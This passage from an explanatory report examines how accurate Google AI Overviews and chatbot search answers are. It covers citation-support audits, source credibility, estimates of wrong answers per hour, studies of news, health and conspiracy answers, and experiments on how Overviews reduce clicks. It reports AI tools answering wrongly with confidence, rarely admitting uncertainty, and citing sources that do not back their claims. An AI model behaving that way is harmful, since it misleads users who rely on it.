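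Length may also explain why the two audits found similar shares of fully supported answers. In Oumi's February test, 44% of the correct answers were fully supported, close to the 41.9% for Xu and colleagues, even though Oumi found three times as many unsupported claims. An answer to a SimpleQA question can be short, perhaps only two or three claims, so it has fewer claims that could be unsupported.

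The shares of fully supported answers may be a little too high, because the model that split the Overviews into claims missed about a sixth of the facts. An Overview could have counted as fully supported because the model missed its only unsupported statement.

### Support is a poor guide to truth

The evidence that well-supported answers are also accurate is weak, so checking an answer's links may not show whether it is correct. In Oumi's test, accuracy rose between October and February while support from the linked sources fell.

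Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between the share of an Overview's cited statements that had support and its score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was still very weak (0.06) for shorter questions, which are closer to ordinary searches. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

One explanation is that the model writes much of the answer from memory and Google then finds pages that seem to fit, so a good answer could have bad citations. Another is that some of the pages are themselves out of date or mistaken, so following them closely doesn't help. Agnoli and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Errors by the automated judges would also weaken any correlation, so there may be a modest one they couldn't detect.

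Readers can still learn from opening the links if the pages are good, whatever the Overview said. But the number of links under an answer, or even the fact that they hold up when checked, is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### Whether the cited pages are credible

Two large studies reached opposite conclusions about the credibility of the sources in AI Overviews. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that Overviews cite significantly more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than traditional search results do. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cite more credible sites than the rest of the first page.

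The studies measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news and media sources. It had rated only about a fifth of the sites in their data, so the credibility measure probably left out most of the hospital, shop and hobby sites that people find through Google. They also combined the "medium" and "low" ratings into one low-credibility group, so a site that is sometimes careless with facts counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories.

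Xu and colleagues rated websites with a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters gets 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, and those on the first page averaged 0.611. Scores were available for 60% of the links in Overviews and 49% of the others.

A finer scale does not explain the disagreement, though it can detect differences that broad categories miss. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison using Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-accuracy rating, the Overviews still scored better. A third measure, based on which news sites link to each other, showed no significant difference.

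A better explanation is that the studies compared the Overviews with different things. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search, and found that half led to social media, video sites and other platforms with little editorial control, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. When they looked only at the links nearest the top, the Overviews no longer had an advantage.

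| First-page links included | Average score, Overview sources | Average score, first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The averages for Overviews vary slightly because each row includes only searches with enough rated links. The differences are small except in the last row. The first few rows matter most because people tend to look at the first three to five results, according to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite. An Overview's sources are slightly less credible than the top link, but more credible than a video or forum thread further down the page.

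Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with the top five search results, checking the pages for things such as a named medical author or a disclosure of funding. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six criteria and about the same on the other two.

The two large studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. Aral and colleagues used older collections of real queries and searched from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues searched for trending topics from one place in the United States in spring 2026, and Google may have changed how it picks sources between the two studies. Together, the studies give little reason to think that Overviews draw on much better or much worse sources than the top ordinary results.

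Less is known about chatbots. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites come to appear in AI answers, describes an audit in which 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. A newer concern is that AI answers may cite AI-generated pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detection tool on pages cited by four AI search engines and found that about 16% appeared to be AI-generated, though such tools make mistakes. An AI-generated page can be accurate, but it may also repeat a model's error and then seem to confirm it.

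Better sources would not necessarily fix the other problems. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources was largely independent of whether its claims were supported. In Oumi's test, Google cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones, a difference too small to help anyone spot a wrong answer.

### Millions of wrong answers an hour

After Oumi's test, many news outlets used its error rate to estimate a worldwide total of wrong answers. Popular Science wrote of "millions of wrong answers every hour", the New York Times of tens of millions, and TechSpot of more than 57 million. These totals all rely on the same test, but they also depend on how many searches people make and how many of those searches produce an Overview.

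The calculation is:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share with an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong

Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. To reach TechSpot's figure of 57 million wrong answers an hour, every search would have to show an AI Overview, and one Overview in ten would have to be wrong. Not every search shows one. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, is more careful and states the assumption that half do. With an error rate of 9%, this gives 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour.

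Even the 50% figure is uncertain, because estimates depend on which queries are tested. Aral and colleagues got AI Overviews for 67% of their queries in the United States in 2025, but most of those queries were questions. Xu and colleagues got them for 13.7% of trending queries. The table shows how much the total changes with this percentage.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Share of Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
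|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by TechSpot) | 10% | 57 million |
| 67% (Aral and colleagues, US queries) | 9% | 34 million |
| 50% (Chandler) | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 1% (hypothetical) | 0.8 million |

If 9% of AI Overviews are wrong, they would have to appear on about 39% of all searches to produce "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour, meaning at least 20 million. "Millions" is a safer claim. Using the lowest estimate of how often Overviews appear, there would still be two million wrong answers an hour as long as more than about 2.6% of Overviews are wrong.

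The least reliable number in the calculation is the 9%. It comes from difficult questions with one right answer, while the 5 trillion searches include searches for shoes, the weather or the name of a website someone wants to visit. Nobody has published an error rate for a representative sample of Google searches, so the total could be off by a factor of ten.

The totals also count answers shown on a screen, whether or not anyone read or believed them. They are large mainly because people use Google billions of times a day, and a source used that often will produce many errors even if it is very accurate.

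The error rate matters more to an individual. Someone who reads five AI Overviews a day would see a wrong answer about every other day if 9% are wrong, but about once every three weeks if 1% are.

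## Errors in news, health and disputed subjects

A wrong answer about an illness or an election might do more harm than a wrong opening year for a museum, so researchers have audited such subjects separately. They often find much higher percentages of faulty answers than in tests of trivia and trending searches, partly because they count more kinds of fault. An answer about the news can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out one side of a dispute.

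### What broadcasters found in news answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots the same 30 news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the project with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash. The other two, Copilot and Perplexity, did not let users choose a model.

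The questions came from people's searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers picked ones that most of the broadcasters had covered, without considering how hard they were. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

The broadcasters had 271 journalists grade the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, avoided adding a slant that the source didn't have, and gave enough context for a non-expert. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

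Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. The table breaks down the significant problems.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the most problems overall but the fewest significant factual errors. Most of its problems were with sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical segment from the station as if it were news. The link it gave for the segment led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

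The 45% figure therefore overstates the share of news answers that are false, because an answer with no links could count towards it even if every sentence was true. Significant factual errors appeared in 17% of answers, or 20% if misquotations are included. That is still a lot for questions about the news, and results varied widely between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

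The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the chatbots' names doesn't remove that interest, although project teams did check that every significant problem had clear evidence. A bigger limitation is that nobody graded ordinary news articles by the same five criteria. Some articles would presumably also lack context or blur opinion and fact.

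The answers did seem to be improving. In a smaller test in December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In the BBC's part of the 2025 test, the figure was 37%. Some of this drop may come from the questions. The organisers of the larger project had to choose them further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which chatbots handle badly. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5%, so the chatbots did not improve by declining more often.

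The test did not cover AI Overviews. The organisers considered including them, but Google often didn't show one for current news. An article on a University of Edinburgh blog nevertheless applies the result to them, referring to "a world where 45% of AI Overviews already contain at least one significant error".

The EBU said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly (EBU, 2025), but it does not appear to have published another round. It was still using the 2025 figures when it called for stronger rules on AI at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before the first of those figures came out.

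Two more recent audits, both from 2026, give very different impressions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, grades repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and calls the results mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated policies as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

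Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, had experts judge 12,542 answers from four of the most used chatbots in America. The company's *Introducing NewsBench* put the chance of a materially flawed answer about the US midterm elections at 90%. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. An accurate answer with one such citation would count as flawed, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of how often voters got false information.

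### The Tow Center's 60%

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of its test queries. This is probably the most misunderstood figure about AI search, because the queries were very different from what most people ask.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools: ChatGPT Search, two versions of Perplexity, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They then checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and address.

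Perplexity's free version did best, with 37% of its answers wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. An answer could be wrong in this test without misstating anything about the events in the article. The tools might have done much better or worse if asked what had happened, but the test can't show which.

The researchers also did not ask people to identify the excerpts, so the study had no human baseline. They chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. This makes the tools' failures look bad, since anyone could have done the task by pasting the text into Google. But the study is not a fair comparison of AI and traditional search, because the researchers excluded excerpts on which Google failed.

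Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites. In those cases the researchers expected the tools to report that they couldn't find the article, rather than answer correctly, but few tools reported this. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception and declined more questions than it answered.

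In the test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, so readers who followed those links would not have found the cited source.

The Tow Center's researchers warned that the findings did not extend to all models or news organisations, and that repeating the same queries would probably give different answers. Articles that repeated the figure left out these warnings. Nolan's *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (2025) described the task accurately, but its headline could apply to any answer with citations. Digital Content Next's *AI search has a news citation problem* (2025) went further and reported that over 60% of AI-generated responses contain incorrect or misleading information. It also listed AI Overviews, Claude and Meta AI among the tools, which the Tow Center had not tested.

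### Pregnancy and baby care

One way to look for errors in health information without a panel of doctors is to check whether Google's answers contradict each other. Google's results page sometimes shows both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from a single web page and displays as a direct answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for questions about pregnancy and baby care.

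Researchers sent Google 1,508 questions on 8 and 9 April 2025. Most came from a public collection of searches on Microsoft's Bing, and the rest were reworded versions of such questions. Google showed an Overview for 84% of them, although it says it limits Overviews on highly sensitive topics. It showed both an Overview and a snippet for 322 questions.

Three people compared the answers and found that about a third of the pairs were inconsistent. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six. One was about whether it is safe to eat feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. In another 18.7% of the pairs, the answers gave different numbers, such as ages or durations. Another 11.8% differed in other ways, such as in how serious they made a risk sound.

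Hu and colleagues did not check which answers were medically correct, so their one-third figure measures how often a parent would see conflicting advice and can't be turned into an error rate for Overviews. When an Overview and a snippet directly contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but it could be the snippet. They can also give different age ranges for a baby's first tooth without either range helping or harming a parent much. And they can agree and both be wrong.

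The audit gives clearer evidence about warnings. Google says Overviews tell people when it is important to consult an expert, but only 11% of those in the audit did so, compared with 7% of the snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice, and some, such as how to fold a nappy, presumably don't. Explicit advice to see a professional was more common for questions they had reworded to ask whether something was safe or unsafe, where a warning is more obviously useful, but it still appeared in no more than 21% of Overviews.

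Some results were better for Google. Nearly all the Overviews were relevant to the question. Among the most frequently linked websites, shops and social media made up 17% of the links in Overviews and 35% of the ordinary results. Google also withheld some bad answers from users. Hu and colleagues found 157 Overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had generated but not displayed. These were less relevant than the visible ones and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

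### The Guardian's health examples

Audits like this one can miss rare answers that would do serious harm. Journalists tend to find such answers by looking for them, as in The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026). The advice in one Overview was that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

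Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) lists further examples. An Overview described the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice". The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, got different answers when it repeated a search.

Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the vast majority of Overviews were factual, and that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Google and the Guardian could both be right, because the Guardian's examples show that dangerous answers occur but, since they weren't a random sample, not how often. Google's comparison with snippets is not very reassuring, because Hu and colleagues found that Overviews and snippets often conflicted.

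About ten days after the first report, Google removed some of the summaries. Gregory (2026) wrote in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that experts had called one of the Guardian's examples, about liver function tests, "dangerous" and "alarming". Removing an answer fixes the searches that a newspaper has found, but it does less for someone who words the question differently or has a disease that no journalist looked up. Gregory's follow-up, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, criticised Google for not showing prominently enough its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

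Systematic medical audits, such as the one by Agnoli and colleagues, have mostly examined citations. An earlier project, SourceCheckup, tested GPT-4o with web search on medical questions. Everything PR, a public-relations site, reports that about 30% of the model's statements lacked support and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. SourceCheckup's automated checker agreed with the consensus of medical experts 88.7% of the time, slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another. Like other citation audits, the project did not measure how often the advice itself was wrong.

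### Conspiracy theories

The wording of a search on a disputed subject can contain a false assumption. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) studied how Google responds to such searches, using two conspiracy theories. One holds that the trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The other concerns "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a plot to monitor and control residents.

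For each subject, the researchers used general searches, such as "15-minute cities", and searches that a believer might make, such as "15 minute city segregation". They based these searches on online forums and Google Trends, then collected the first page of Google results for a week in January 2026.

Most Overviews for the believers' searches rejected the conspiracy theory, but they often did little more than call it misinformation. The results were worse for 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One Overview, for the search "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", described control as the focus of critics' backlash, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

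This example shows how much the grading depends on judgment. Critics do say this, so an Overview that reports it does not state a falsehood. The objection is that it treats a baseless fear as a reasonable concern, and another grader might judge it differently. The ordinary results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

Google may handle chemtrails better because it has worked on the subject for longer. Researchers criticised its chemtrail results in 2015, and it ranked problematic pages lower. Chatbots seem to show a similar pattern. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT 3.5 and an early Grok, about conspiracy theories. Their safeguards were selective and seemed strongest for racist content and for theories about national traumas such as the 9/11 attacks.

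The Australian result seems to conflict with the pregnancy audit, in which Hu and colleagues also varied their wording, asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" to see if the Overview would lean the same way. They found no statistically significant effect, but p was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08), so a modest effect is possible. The two studies also changed the wording in different ways. Swapping "safe" for "unsafe" keeps the same subject, which many medical pages cover. Adding "segregation" to a search about urban planning directs the search to pages that connect the two, and conspiracy theorists may have written many of those.

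### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

It is tempting to combine these audits into one error rate for serious subjects, but they measure different things.

| Audit | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | News answers with any significant problem, including missing sources | 45% |
| Forum AI | Election answers with an error, a partisan lean or a state-controlled source | 90% |
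| CJR | Excerpts for which the tool misidentified the source | Over 60% |
| Hu and colleagues | Overview and snippet pairs that were inconsistent | About 33% |
| Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam | Overviews on 15-minute cities that treated false claims as part of a legitimate debate | 12.5% |

These five numbers average about 48%, but that average does not correspond to any actual error rate. Even a single audit can produce very different figures. The broadcasters' 45% falls to about 34% without Gemini, and to 17% if only significant factual errors count.

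The audits share some weaknesses. They covered subjects where problems were expected to matter, and none used a representative sample of what people ask. None measured how often people would have been misinformed by reading ordinary links instead. Because grading by hand is slow, most of the results describe models that companies have since replaced.

The studies also found that the systems seldom declined to answer or referred users to an expert, and a change of grading would be unlikely to alter that finding. The news chatbots refused 17 of 3,113 questions, most of the tools the Tow Center tested guessed more often than they said they couldn't answer, and few of the pregnancy Overviews suggested asking a doctor.

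These findings do not show that AI search answers are wrong more often about health or politics than about other subjects. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health claims had better support than average. The stronger reason for caution on these subjects is the harm a mistake can do.

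## What placing the answer at the top of the page does

Someone who asks Google how long paint takes to dry may see an AI Overview before any links. To read anything else, they have to scroll down, choose a page, wait for it to load and find the right passage. Stopping at the Overview takes no effort, and people can do it without having any opinion about AI.

Some people could therefore be using AI search answers because they appear at the top of the page, without having decided to trust them. How much of this use placement explains depends on how often Overviews appear and whether they change what people do next.

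### How often Overviews appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an Overview differ widely, mainly because researchers have sampled different queries.

| Study | Searches | Date | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Pew Research Center | A representative panel's own searches | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Desktop users' own searches | January–February 2026 | About 41% |

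Just over half of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues collected were about sports, and 9.8% of those got an Overview. But leaving out sports raises the overall rate only to 17.8%. Trending queries also tend to be short. Two-word queries made up 41% of the sample and got an Overview 3.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for queries of six words or more. Fewer than 8% of the queries were questions, and these got an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest.

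How often Google showed an Overview also depended on the subject. It showed one for 7.5% of the trending queries about politics, 26.6% of those about health and 46.1% of those about hobbies and leisure.

The other two estimates come from searches that people made for their own purposes. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), gives the 18% figure. The highest estimate comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University. It was 42% in their April draft and 41% in a June revision. Google probably showed more Overviews in early 2026 than it had ten months earlier, but the participants also differed. Agarwal and Sen recruited only people who regularly used Google on a computer, whereas Pew's panel was meant to represent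 all US adults.

For an American searching at a computer in 2026, 41% is probably the best estimate of the share of searches that show an Overview. People in the experiment who used Google as normal made about 98 searches in two weeks, so at that rate they would have seen an Overview about three times a day.

### Pew's browsing data

Pew's study followed 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google queries and visited results pages 91,121 times. In April the researchers collected the results pages for these searches to see which had an Overview, then looked at what each person had done after each search.

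| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | About 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a website that wasn't among the results.

Some of these categories are rough. "Ended the browsing session" means the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so it includes someone who switched to a messaging app to pass on the answer. The 1% covers only the first three sources in each Overview, the most a desktop page displayed without another click. The researchers also collected the pages weeks later, so some results had probably changed. A click on a result that had since disappeared would have counted as going to a different website, which may be one reason both click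 rates are so low.

The more serious problem is that Google chooses which searches get an Overview. Someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may not open a page even without an Overview. Someone who types an airline's name probably wants its website and is less likely to get an Overview. People would then click less often on results pages with Overviews even if the Overviews had no effect.

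Chapekis and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a statistical model that accounted for query length, whether the query was a question, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. For short queries that weren't questions, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high with an Overview, and the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. For questions, the odds of ending the session were only about 18% higher with an Overview, partly because people who asked questions were more likely to end the session anyway.

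The model can't account for what the person searching wanted. Two queries can have the same length and grammar but very different purposes, so Chapekis and colleagues do not conclude that Overviews caused the difference. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported.

### Hiding the Overviews

To test whether Overviews reduce clicks, Agarwal and Sen hid them from randomly chosen participants and compared those participants' behaviour with that of people who still saw Overviews. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had them install a Chrome extension. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part in the main study. According to PPC Land, the researchers excluded 19 people who worked on rating Google's search results, because they might search differently from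 other people.

For two weeks, the extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed every Overview for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. When it removed an Overview, it moved the other results up to close the gap. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece by a researcher who commented on the paper at a seminar, reports that only one participant thought the study was about Overviews. People are therefore unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

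*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5% when they appeared. These figures revise the 38% and 33% in the April draft.

| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
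| Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% |

The 34.5% is the relative increase from 54% to 73%. Out of every 100 searches with an Overview, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway, and the Overview added another 19. People still opened a page in the other 27.

Zero-click searches are a poor measure of reliance on AI. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. But in Agarwal and Sen's April draft, half of the searches by people who saw no Overviews also ended that way. Google has long displayed sports scores and basic facts on the results page, and people sometimes reword a search before clicking.

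Two checks make it more likely that the Overviews caused the drop in clicks. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension had no other effect. After the two weeks, the researchers also swapped which group saw Overviews. Sen told Seufert in the interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that about 60% of participants still had the extension and that the results were consistent with the first round.

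People who search without clicking may have believed the Overview, or they may have doubted it and given up. Either way, they didn't open a page from the results that could have corrected it. Searchers seldom opened the cited sources either. Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of clicks came from links inside Overviews, which works out to about three clicks for every 100 searches with an Overview. That is more than Pew found but still few.

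### People who distrust AI also click less

If people stopped at Overviews because they trusted AI, hiding the Overviews should have little effect on those who don't trust it. Agarwal and Sen asked participants at the start how much they trusted AI-generated information, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hiding the Overviews led to 0.19 more clicks per search among those who answered 3 or lower, and about 0.27 more among those who answered 4 or 5. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

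The effect could still be somewhat larger among people who trust AI, since the study was too small to measure the difference precisely. But people with less trust clearly changed their behaviour too. Comfort with using AI tools made more difference. Hiding the Overviews led to about 0.28 more clicks per search among the more comfortable participants and 0.15 among the rest.

The effect was also larger among people over 37, the median age in the study, than among younger people. Older adults are much less likely to use chatbots, so this fits the idea that Overviews affect people who would not have gone looking for an AI answer.

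### The first thing on the page

More than 87% of the Overviews in the experiment were at the top of the page, above all the unpaid results, and nearly all of the effect on clicks came from these. In the April draft, hiding an Overview at the top raised clicks per search from 0.32 to 0.60. Hiding one lower down barely changed them, from 0.68 to 0.69.

The researchers planned to compare positions before they saw any data, so they did not choose the comparison because it gave a striking result. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan they registered the day before recruitment began, lists position among the comparisons.

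The experiment doesn't show that moving every Overview down the page would restore the lost clicks. Google decided where each Overview went, and it may put them lower on searches where people are likely to want a particular website. That would fit the click rates, since people who had an Overview lower down the page clicked about as often as people whose searches produced no Overview. To separate the effect of position from that of the type of search, an experiment would have to vary the position of the same Overview at random.

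Still, position plausibly matters, because people pay most attention to whatever is at the top. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks to Overviews, going from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Answers at the top of the page, such as extracted snippets, also reduced clicks before AI wrote them, according to earlier research cited by Chapekis and colleagues.

The effect was clearest for informational searches, where the person wants to learn something. These made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something, though they had fewer of these to study.

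### Whether people miss the Overviews

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. People without Overviews gave nearly identical ratings to those who had seen them, about 4 out of 5. The two groups were also about equally likely to keep the extension installed.

If people valued Overviews highly, they should have been less satisfied without them. Agarwal told Seufert that people use an Overview and get some value from it when it has the best spot on the page, but don't look for it when it is gone. On this view, people often use Overviews more because of where Google puts them than because they prefer them.

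Another possible explanation for the result is that Overviews changed only a few searches. People in the experiment saw an Overview in about 40 of their 98 searches. If it stopped them from clicking in 19% of those, only about eight searches in two weeks went differently. Saving a minute on each would be a benefit, but few people would remember it when rating Google as a whole. Agarwal acknowledged in the same interview that the survey could have missed small improvements in convenience.

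Radsch takes the survey as evidence that users gain nothing measurable from Overviews. The ratings show that people didn't feel worse off without Overviews, but not that the Overviews were useless. They also can't show whether people ended up with correct information, since someone who reads that a museum opened in 1987 may be just as satisfied as someone who reads the right year, 1986, if the first reader never learns of the mistake. Agarwal and Sen did not test what participants had learned, so the experiment can't show whether Overviews left people better or worse informed.

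### People sent to AI Mode

The survey did detect a large change in the third group, whom the extension sent to AI Mode. They rated their overall satisfaction and the quality of the information more than a point lower than people using ordinary Google did, and the ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. This makes it less likely that the questions were too crude to detect a difference.

Many people in this group did not put up with AI Mode for the full two weeks. They either uninstalled the study's extension, which meant losing a bonus payment, or installed another one that added "udm=14" to the address of each Google search. This code makes Google show a plain page of web links. Agarwal and Sen counted anyone who did this as a dropout.

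The researchers treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because so many people left. Those who disliked it most were probably the first to leave, so the ratings from those who stayed may be too favourable. Those who stayed clicked through to other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which would, if anything, overstate the AI Mode figure.

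The people in the experiment got AI Mode every time they searched, even when they only wanted to reach their bank's website. Their ratings show that people dislike having AI Mode forced on them for everything, but are weak evidence of how well it works for someone who chooses it for a complicated question. The ratings are therefore compatible with the more than 1 billion monthly users that Google reports for AI Mode, since those users mostly chose to open it and could go back to ordinary results for their next search.

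The difference between the groups also suggests that placement works because even people who don't want an Overview have little reason to avoid it. People went to some trouble to get away from an interface that got in their way, but an Overview is much less of a nuisance because the ordinary results are still below it.

### Google's response

Google does not appear to have responded publicly to the experiment. Its head of Search set out the company's position on the general question in a post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that people were searching more and were happier with the search engine. Reid accepted that some people who want a quick answer may not click any further.

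Google could be right about total clicks even if Overviews reduce clicks per search, because people might search more. The experiment found no significant change in the number of searches, but the estimate was imprecise. People without Overviews made about five fewer searches on average, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22 fewer to 12 more. Overviews may well lead people to search somewhat more, but any extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks in the experiment. People who saw Overviews made about 16 visits to other websites in two weeks from searches for which Google produced an Overview, compared with about 24 for people who didn't see them.

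Reid also wrote that clicks had become more valuable, meaning that people were less likely to go straight back to the results. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how often people went back, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed. Sen told Seufert that Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't record.

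Google has since released more figures, but they don't settle the matter. In July 2026, Google's Nick Fox said that its AI search features send billions of clicks to websites each week. Outsiders can't check this number, as Southern (2026) points out in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*. Around the start of December, Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from these features. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, reports Google's claim that half of the sites appearing in these features every day have a better click-through rate (how often people click a link when Google shows it) there than across Search as a whole.

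The first click-through rates from website owners vary widely. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, collected data from about ten sites, whose rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. The combined rate was 0.15%, but one site accounted for 92.8% of the appearances. These rates are for individual links, and an Overview usually has several, so the chance that a reader opens at least one is higher.

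More importantly, as Wilson-Beales notes, the new figures cannot show how many people would have clicked without an AI answer. A website could have a good click-through rate in Overviews and still have lost many visits because of them. Google could measure this by hiding Overviews from a random group of users, and Agarwal assumes it has done so internally.

### Phones and changing habits

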